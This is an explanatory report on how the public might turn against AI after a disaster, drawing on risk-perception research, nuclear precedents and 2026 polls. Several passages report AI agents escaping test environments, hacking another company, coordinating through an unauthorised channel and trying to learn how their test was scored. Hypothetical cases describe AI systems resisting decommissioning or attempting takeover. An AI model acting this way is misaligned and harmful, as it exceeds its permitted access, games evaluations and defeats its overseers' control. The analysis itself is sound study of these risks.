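# Public backlash and anti-AI movements after an AI-caused disaster

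## What an AI-caused disaster and a backlash would consist of

A backlash against a technology is a rise in opposition to it after an event, as happened with nuclear power after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked since at least 2019 whether AI would face a backlash if an AI system did serious damage in full view of the public and people then managed to stop it. As of October 2026, there is no established case of an AI system causing mass casualties. Any answer is therefore a forecast, which has to rely on research into which risks frighten people, the record of nuclear, chemical and food disasters, and the polls, protests and elections that already concern AI.

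### The event

In the rest of this report, an AI-caused disaster is an event in which an AI system's actions, or people's use of it, contribute materially to serious and visible harm short of human extinction. AI contributes materially if the harm would have been smaller or less likely without it, even if there were other causes. The harm must be visible because the public cannot react to harm it doesn't know about.

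Official definitions are close to this one. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up a scale for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar severity. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted this last test from the United Nations and the Red Cross. Because it depends on capacity to cope rather than the number of deaths, a long blackout with few deaths could count as a disaster, while a larger number of deaths spread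 across a country might not.

There is no agreement on where the thresholds lie in practice. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident is too big for one country to handle alone. There is more agreement that incidents should be defined by their effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts an effects-based definition, and the OECD wording covers both misuse and malfunction, so an event can qualify whether or not a human or machine intended it.

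Public reaction, though, depends a good deal on how the harm came about, because each kind of event gives people someone different to blame. It helps to separate four kinds.

An AI system may act against its operators. The kind most likely to do so is an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools and little human direction. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagined an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that seizes resources and resists being decommissioned. The extreme case is a takeover attempt, in which an AI system tries to seize lasting control from humans. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, gives a small-scale version in which a system of roughly human intelligence tries to take over a data center and people stop it before it does significant harm. The clearest real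 case so far did limited damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human directing them, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security).

A failed takeover attempt is plausible enough to plan for, though some people doubt that one could happen. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. Any disaster that humanity survives would then almost have to come from a much weaker system. That may be right about superintelligence, but a weaker system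 could still try to take over and fail. Present systems have uneven abilities, and an agent could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at foreseeing that engineers will cut the power. An agent might also gamble on bad odds if it expected its makers to retrain it soon. The argument does establish that the public would be seeing a weak system and could easily draw the wrong lesson from having beaten it.

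The second kind is deliberate misuse, in which people use AI to do harm they already intended. The public then divides its anger between the AI company and the criminal, terrorist or hostile state responsible. The third is an accident in a system that relies on AI, such as a failure in software that balances a power grid or sets drug doses. In that case, the operator who installed the software looks as culpable as the developer who built it.

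The last kind of event is harmless but reveals a danger. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. A near miss is not a disaster by any definition, but it can still change minds if people hear about it, which they often don't. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, points out that when Anthropic reported a model escaping its test environment that April, deep inside a 244-page technical document, almost no one reacted.

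Real events will fall into more than one of these categories. The same essay describes hackers who misused Anthropic's Claude to break into a Mexican water utility. Without being asked, the model also identified the systems that run the physical equipment and planned a route to them.

### The reaction

People also use "backlash" to mean falling poll numbers, crowds outside an office or a brick through a window. These do not have to happen together.

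| Part of a backlash | What changes | What one can count |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Which side people take on AI | Poll answers for and against |
| Salience | How much AI weighs with people when they vote or act | Share of people who name AI as a top problem |
| Protest | How many people act together in public | Marches, group members, donations |
| Demands for bans | Calls to halt an activity for good, or for a time (a moratorium) | Petitions, bills, local ballots |
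| Votes | Whether candidates gain or lose over AI | Election results, campaign positions |
| Hostility toward people | Threats, harassment or violence against those who build AI | Police reports, court cases |

Opinion takes the least effort of these. A person can tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then vote on rent and petrol prices. That person's opinion is against AI, but the issue has low salience for them. A disaster may raise the salience without changing the opinion, and an analyst who looked only at the shares for and against AI would report that the disaster had no effect.

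Protest depends on organization, and because a small minority can supply all of the marchers, it can grow while average opinion stays the same. Political scientists have studied this stage in work on focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilize, but less reliably, and groups often worked to contain an issue after an event as well as to expand it. The outcome varied with the nature of the event and with who was already active in the field.

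Bans and votes depend on institutions that can block them. A ban needs a legislator willing to sponsor it, and voters cannot punish a party over AI if the other party holds the same position. Hostility toward individuals needs only a handful of people and no institution's cooperation, so it can rise even while the wider public is calming down.

Anger after a disaster can also lead to more use of AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong written after July 2026, argues that a cyberattack carried out with AI would most likely increase spending on AI for cyber defence. The public can therefore be frightened without being hostile to AI, so fear and hostility need to be measured separately.

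### Three scenarios

Three imagined events serve as test cases from here on. Only their effects matter, so the technical route to each stays blank.

In scenario A, AI agents escape control and black out several regions for a week, and hundreds of people die. Engineers stop the agents, and investigators publish evidence that leaves little doubt about what happened. Of the three scenarios, this is the closest to a failed takeover attempt, and it is far more severe than any cyberattack in the post's list of precedents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, caused shortages across the Southeast, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Both attacks happened before capable AI agents existed.

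Scenario B is a pandemic in which many people suspect that AI helped someone make the pathogen, but nobody can prove it. The harm could be far greater than in scenario A, since COVID-19 caused roughly 15 to 35 million extra deaths by the figures in the same post. But scenario B lacks attribution, the public assignment of an event to a cause and a responsible party. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed years later, and investigators in scenario B would have to show not only where the pathogen came from but also that an AI system had given meaningful help. People would probably also hear many competing explanations. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes COVID-19 as a massive focusing event accompanied by a flood of misinformation and political polarization.

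In scenario C, AI agents break into a company's systems and take some data and credentials before the company shuts them out. Nobody dies, and the breach falls short of a disaster as defined above. It is included because it resembles what happened in July 2026, which provides evidence of how the public reacts to such news. Comparing it with scenario A also helps separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of a clear cause, since both scenarios have a clear cause but only A has deaths. If the public barely reacts to C but would react to A, then most of the reaction to A would be due to the deaths.

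### How to forecast the reaction

The forecast starts from what people thought of AI the day before the event, which limits how far opinion can shift. If seven in ten people already want stricter rules, a disaster cannot persuade many more, so its effect will have to be on how important people consider the issue or how much they protest. The forecaster then finds past disasters that people blamed on a technology, and measures how far opinion, protest and law moved from their own starting points and for how long. The last step is to adjust for the differences between AI and reactors or crops, and between scenario A and Chernobyl. These include the number of deaths, how certain the cause is, how much people depend on the technology, and whether organized opponents already existed. Each difference raises or lowers the estimate, usually by an amount the forecaster has to judge without a formula.

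CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) draws on the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima to warn that a single large-scale AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation. Part of its evidence is that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, while nearly two thirds opposed it by 1984. But that shift took about a decade, and the Three Mile Island accident happened partway through, in 1979. We can't determine from those two figures alone how much of the fall in support the accident caused.

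There are two worse problems. Few disasters are big enough to compare with scenario A, involve a new technology that could be blamed, and have decent polls from before and after. And the cases that come to mind are the ones that a backlash made famous, which can distort forecasts. Suppose three out of ten disasters raised opposition by 20 points and the other seven had no effect. A forecaster who remembers only the three will predict a rise of 20 points, although the average is 6 and the most common result is zero. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry on focusing events, cautions that such events work differently at different times and in different policy fields. The only remedy is to look for disasters that changed little and give them the same weight as Chernobyl.

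The remaining weakness of the method is that AI differs from the technologies in the historical cases. A reactor stands in one place and a government can refuse to license it, while a shopper who distrusts modified maize can buy another kind. An AI model is software that its owner can copy and sell for thousands of purposes at once, and many of the people angry at it after a disaster would still be using it at work. AI also changes fast, so a law written for the model that caused the disaster may take effect when that model is two generations old. None of the historical cases had all of these features. The method therefore predicts the direction of a reaction, and which parts of it will move first, more reliably than its size.

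### "Warning shots"

Much of the existing thinking on this question uses the term "warning shot", meaning an event that makes a larger future danger believable to the public or to governments. Christiano used the phrase in March 2019, when he wrote that society might not manage a response to the risk of AI systems failing together "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to learn from. The FAQ entry credits him with the first use in AI safety writing, and it was at least an early one. A year later Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined the term by its effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism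 movement, defines it more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by raising concern. It calls lesser events "warning signs" but notes that writers mix the two terms up. By the summer of 2026 the phrase had reached Congress and was being used more loosely. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, applied it to that year's breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

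Opinion is split on whether a real disaster would bring action. In 2025, CNAS expected a strong reaction and worried that it would harm American innovation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds it quite plausible that no event will ever produce an appropriate response, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is nearly as pessimistic. It notes that research on making viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions after COVID-19, even though a laboratory leak had not been ruled out, and it predicts that AI companies might respond to an AI-made bioweapon by asking to build better AI for defence. But it also notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, and it suggests that politicians who were ready in advance could similarly turn a minor AI catastrophe into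 a ban on superintelligence. The two camps are partly talking about different outcomes. CNAS was concerned with public trust and the pace of innovation, while the pessimists ask whether governments would halt work on superintelligence. Both could be right about the same disaster, because a country could turn bitterly against AI, block data centers and vote out politicians who support the industry, yet still allow companies to train the most capable models.

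## Why some risks are dreaded more than others

Scenario A, the blackout caused by AI agents, kills hundreds of people in a week. Traffic crashes kill about 700 people in the United States in an ordinary week, and most drivers give it little thought. People's reactions depend on more than the death toll, and psychologists have been trying to measure the other factors since the 1970s.

### How researchers measure dread

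Their standard method is called the psychometric paradigm. A researcher asks people how risky each hazard on a list is, then has them rate every hazard on scales for its other qualities. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) lists nine typical scales. They cover whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, whether the people exposed know about the risk, whether scientists do, whether the people exposed can control it, and whether it is new. They also cover whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or feel great dread, and how fatal it is.

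The researcher averages the answers on each scale, which gives each hazard nine numbers. Many of these rise and fall together. For example, if people think a hazard could kill thousands at once, they usually also dread it and consider it fatal. Factor analysis uses this overlap to describe each hazard with fewer numbers. In its simplest form, it finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures the most variation between hazards, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If these two sums capture most of the variation, each hazard can be shown as a point on a two-dimensional plot.

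In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. Two factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings, and nuclear power sat near the undesirable end of almost every scale. Slovic's review article *Perception of Risk* (1987) presented a larger map, based on 81 hazards and 18 scales. One axis was dread, which was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how they split risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards seen as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and unknown to science. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity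 was much less closely related to either judgment.

A dread risk is one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal, whatever its expected death toll. Slovic's article also reported how four groups ranked 30 hazards. The League members and a group of students put nuclear power first, members of a business club put it eighth, and professional risk assessors put it twentieth. Only the professionals' order roughly followed annual deaths.

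Later work has supported the dread axis better than the unfamiliarity axis. Hussain and colleagues collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, far more than any earlier study. Two components again explained almost 80% of the variation, but nearly all of that came from the first, which resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied nine scales to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together in every case, but for half of these risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor. This makes reactions to AI harder to forecast, because loss of control is the most distinctive trait of a rogue AI system and its link to dread is among the least stable.

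### What dread does to choices

Dread also affects how useful people think a technology is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that the riskier people thought something was, the less useful they thought it, even though risky technologies often survive because they are useful. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by how much they like or dislike it overall. Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested this by giving people information about only one of the two. People who learned that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. If the same holds for AI, a disaster would make it seem less useful as well as more dangerous, even to people whose own AI software was still working well.

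In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla and colleagues (2019) estimated how much dread reduces support for nuclear power. They asked Americans to build a future electricity supply from several sources and showed them each source's risks. Some participants saw the sources' names, while others saw only the same risk figures. Those who saw the word "nuclear" chose about 40% less nuclear power. Abdulla and colleagues attribute the gap to dread, but some of it may be due to concerns the figures left out, such as waste and weapons. The choices were also hypothetical. Researchers could run the same test for AI by describing the same blackout to two groups, blaming AI agents in one version and a software fault in the other.

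People's behaviour after September 11, 2001 is stronger evidence, though messier. Many Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of earlier years and estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the number who died aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated roughly 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), who adjusted for weather, trends and other influences, put the total as high as 2,300.

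Su and colleagues (2009) argued that stress explained the rise in road deaths after the September 11 attacks better than avoidance of planes. They found no unusual rise in driving across the country, and a rise in deaths mainly in the Northeast, where more drivers were also impaired by drink or drugs. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied that driving had risen most near New York and in states where it was an easy substitute for flying, and that deaths had risen with it. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, people in Spain took fewer trains, but López-Rousseau (2005) found no rise in road traffic or road deaths. The number of Americans who died because they drove instead of flying remains uncertain. The avoidance itself is well established, and it happened quickly because anyone could do it alone by not buying a ticket.

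### From one event to a wider alarm

Slovic's 1987 article also explained why some small accidents have large consequences. An event has signal value to the extent that people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills dozens may barely change how people see trains, since people know that trains sometimes crash. A reactor or genetics laboratory accident that kills nobody can alarm a whole country if it suggests that the experts do not understand the technology.

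Whether news of a risk reaches the public depends on who passes it on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends each repeat some of the information about an event, leave some out and add their own interpretation. The public responds to the version it receives. That response has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust of the agencies in charge, which can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The same process can also reduce concern about a risk. Radon in homes causes many lung cancers but little alarm, and the AI escape that Anthropic reported in April 2026 went almost unnoticed. The framework helps identify what to watch after an event, but it gives no rule for predicting whether concern will grow or shrink and is a poor source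 of numerical estimates.

Worry about one danger may spread to others especially easily when the dangers come from AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters and AI experts about the likelihood and impact of 18 AI scenarios. Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to expect political and economic harm, and those who expected such harm tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated these likelihoods as more independent of one another. The correlation does not prove that changing one belief would change the others, but it would be expected if a criminal's use of AI could make people more afraid of an AI takeover.

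Heavy coverage of one AI danger also does not seem to reduce concern about the others. DIZH, the digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities, reports on three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI and human extinction remained just as worried about present harms such as job loss and discrimination.

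### What people fear about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to AI in a survey of 1,100 people in Germany, who matched the population on the main demographic measures. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do or be within ten years. About 230 people rated each statement, on scales from −100 to +100.

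| In ten years, AI ... | Perceived risk | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 |
| supervises our private life | +67 | +56 |
| determines warfare | +66 | +24 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +57 | +18 |
| destroys humanity | +42 | −20 |
| decides who gets an important loan | +42 | +36 |

The bottom two rows are odd because respondents gave the end of humanity the same risk score as an automated loan decision. Perhaps they saw extinction as science fiction, although across all 71 statements there was no significant link between how likely people thought something was and how risky they thought it was. If that is the reason, a failed takeover attempt could raise the score a lot, because extinction would be much harder to dismiss as fiction. Criminal misuse already scores near the top, so its score has less room to rise. People also worry about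 loss of control when they think about policy. When Brauner and colleagues asked what the main aim of AI governance should be, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

The affect heuristic appears in the German data too. The riskier people found a statement, the less useful they tended to find it, with a correlation of −0.52. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) also found that people see AI's social risk and its social value as opposites. In the German survey, perceived benefit was a somewhat better predictor than perceived risk of whether people viewed a statement favourably. After a disaster, a company might therefore limit the damage more effectively by showing what its systems are good for than by arguing about their safety, unless the disaster had already spoiled the public's view of both.

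National differences in perceived AI risk are plausible, but the evidence is thin. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from China gave statements about AI an average risk score of +3.5, while 52 people from Germany gave them +18.4. The Chinese group also saw more benefit. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and most were young and well educated. Each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country. Expertise also seems to matter. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. After a disaster, experts who called the incident minor would therefore be addressing a public that sees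 more risk and gives it more weight.

The label matters for AI as it does for nuclear power, at least to some degree. In his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, Livingston (2024) found that people distinguish "artificial intelligence" from "algorithms". He then built an index of aversion to AI and tested two explanations for it: how risky people consider the policy area in which a government uses AI, and how subjective they think decisions in that area are. Both contributed, but perceived risk contributed more.

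These studies describe what people feared in the absence of a disaster. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences but finds little systematic research on how such perceptions form, which is needed to forecast a backlash. News coverage may help shape them. Brauner and colleagues' German survey paper cites an analysis by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) of newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which found that coverage of AI grew and became more negative.

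### The three scenarios, trait by trait

None of these researchers asked people to rate a blackout, pandemic or breach caused by AI, so the "high", "medium" and "low" ratings in the next table are judgements. The last column gives the closest finding that researchers have measured or reported.

| Trait | A: AI agents cause a deadly blackout | B: pandemic, AI role suspected | C: AI agents steal data | Nearest evidence |
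|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | High | High | Medium | Brauner and colleagues: risk of losing human control of AI, +57 |
| Involuntary exposure | High | High | High | *Public health crisis as a stress test*: not always part of dread |
| Many deaths at once | High | Very high | None | The same study: always part of dread |
| Fatal to those affected | Low | Medium | None | The same study: always part of dread |
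| Newness | High | Medium | Medium | *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026): AI is highly novel, on the strength of earlier studies |
| Poorly understood | Medium | High | Low | None for an AI disaster |
| Signal value for AI | High | Uncertain | Medium | *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*: voters link misuse to wider harm |

Scenario B scores highest on dread, but it may do less harm to AI's reputation than scenario A. People would dread the disease, and they would direct some of that dread at AI and some at laboratories, foreign governments or nature. The psychometric scales cannot predict the proportions. In scenario A, most people come through unhurt after a week without hot food or working phones. Blackouts are familiar, but a machine that deliberately causes one and has to be fought is new, and investigators have established that this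 happened.

The public reaction to Scenario C is the hardest to predict. It has no deaths, and data theft is so common that another case may seem like more of the same. But for anyone who understands that no human told the agents to break in, it somewhat resembles the small reactor accident. We would expect indifference based on dread, but alarm based on signal value. The reaction depends on how many people learn that no human was in charge.

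### How far the theory can be trusted

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that the paradigm's success is partly an effect of averaging. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that the usual scales explain around a fifth to a quarter of the variation in individual people's ratings, far less than they explain in average ratings. For example, if hazards' average ratings have a variance of 1 and people's ratings of the same hazard have a variance of 3, a theory that predicts every hazard's average perfectly explains only 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces the variance from disagreement to 3/100, so the same theory then explains 1/1.03, or 97%, of the variation in the averages.

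The German AI survey fits his objection well. Perceived risk and benefit together explain about 96% of how favourably people see the 71 statements, but that figure describes averages. Individual risk ratings have a standard deviation of 56 points, compared with about 19 for the statements' average risk ratings, calculated from the published scores. Squaring the ratio of the two gives the share of variation in individual risk ratings that depends on which AI future someone is rating, only about 11%. The rest comes from differences between people and from careless or unstable answers.

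In the paradigm's defence, a forecast of public reaction is about averages. Individual disagreement matters little when the question is whether a blackout would alarm a country more than a data theft. The paradigm predicts averages well. When Hussain and colleagues tested it on hazards they had held back when fitting their model, the nine scales still explained 82% of the variation in average risk ratings. But Sjöberg had also argued that the standard scales leave things out, such as a sense that people are tampering with nature. The newer data lend him some support, since adding a model of the words that people associate with each risk raised the figure to 91%. Using dread to predict risk ratings is also somewhat circular, because "how much do you dread this?" and "how risky is this?" are nearly the same question.

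So the theory predicts fairly well which events will frighten a population, but not who will join a protest. Trust and worldview might help explain who does. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that people who know little about a hazard, as most people do about AI, judge it largely by whether they trust those who manage it. Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) held that people choose what to fear according to the kind of society they want. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* uses their theory to predict that someone wary of one technology will also be wary of related technologies. But measures of worldview have usually explained only a modest part of the differences in perceived risk, as Sjöberg also pointed out. Background and experience did no better in the German survey, where age, gender and readiness for technology and AI together explained about 6% of the differences in perceived AI risk.

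Fear also produces little backlash unless it leads to political action, and it often doesn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks it low against other issues. It argues that elites and institutions decide the outcome when an issue has low salience, which in the United States has favoured the industry. A frightened traveller in 2001 could act alone and at once, while a voter frightened of AI has to wait for an election and then put AI ahead of other issues. Scenario A would make that ranking easier, since it would be hard to put anything above a week without power while it lasted.

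## Public opinion on AI in 2026 and what incidents have changed

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans already thought AI was bad for society, although no AI disaster had happened. A disaster could therefore turn fewer people against AI than it could have a few years earlier, and its measured effect would depend a lot on what pollsters asked. "AI is bad for society", "AI is bad for me", "development should slow down" and "development should stop" are four different opinions, though they are often conflated in headlines.

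### Four attitudes

Americans view AI's effect on society more negatively than its effect on their own lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm.

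Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. Reuters and Ipsos asked more directly about a slowdown, and 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing while 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

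More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Together, 77% wanted at least a slowdown, but the stop option was temporary. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, because most think the United States must develop it faster than China and many hope for medical discoveries.

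| Poll | Interviews | Sample and margin of error | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Should AI development slow or stop? | Slow down; very few say stop completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | September 17–20 | 1,277 adults, ±3 | Is AI's impact on society negative or positive? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
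| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | September 17–20 | The same | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27 | The same | What should US AI companies do? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
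| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI developing too quickly or too slowly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (ABC News) | October | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos (ABC News) | October | The same | Is AI good or bad for you? | 49% bad, 50% good |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | US voters | Could AI get out of control? | 62% fear it could |

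### How much the wording matters

Two polls in the table asked roughly the same question and got very different results. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI's impact on society was negative, and a month later 57% told ABC that AI was bad for society. Most of the gap probably arises because half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. If the two questions measured the same thing, that undecided half would have split about 31 to 18 in AI's favour. They don't measure exactly the same thing, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that people without a ready opinion are less negative about AI than those who have one, though a disaster could lead them to form a firm view.

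Poll results on the speed of AI development vary as much. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) lists a May 2026 poll for Politico in which 44% said AI was developing too quickly. A YouGov poll for the Economist that month put the figure at 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About two weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 65%. An analyst who had only the two YouGov figures could easily have credited the six-point fall to some reassuring event between them.

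Poll questions that force a choice can produce large majorities. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 80% of voters chose careful development when Fox News asked them to choose between that and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters are almost evenly divided over whether AI will be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%).

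The most alarming headlines are based on questions about what AI could do rather than what it will do. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, though, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These views are compatible, since a person can reasonably worry about a disaster without expecting it.

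### Party, age and country

About eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. The parties differ more over how much harm AI does. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called it bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. CBS, however, found that views did not closely follow party or age, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

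Gaps between the parties can open quickly. Alberto's compilation includes two Marquette Law School polls of Wisconsin voters. In October 2025, 56% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits. By February 2026, the figures were 85% and 55%. Neither party is yet widely trusted to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

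Young people are more negative about AI than older people in most of this polling, even though they use it a lot. In ABC's poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, however, adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to accept the pace of development.

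Opinion varies even more between countries. Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب* (2026), a column in a Saudi newspaper, cites a 2026 survey in which 85% of respondents in China and 50% in Japan thought AI products and services brought more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 38% in the United States and similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The column argues that AI competes with expensive human experts in rich countries, while in poorer countries it offers expertise that people never had. That fits the gap between India (80%) and Britain, but the column's American figures fit it less well, because the people whose expertise AI is most likely to compete with seem to be the most hopeful. In the United States, 60% of households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those earning under $50,000.

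People also trust some powers more than others to regulate AI, which may affect whom they want to take charge after a disaster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

### Two incidents and the polls around them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off. Between July 11 and 13, agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had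 communicated through an unauthorised message board and seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. As in scenario C, nobody died.

The second event was a warning and involved no harm. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the episode drew 142 million views on the social network X alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance in the next decade at more than 10%. Politicians reacted within a day or so. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

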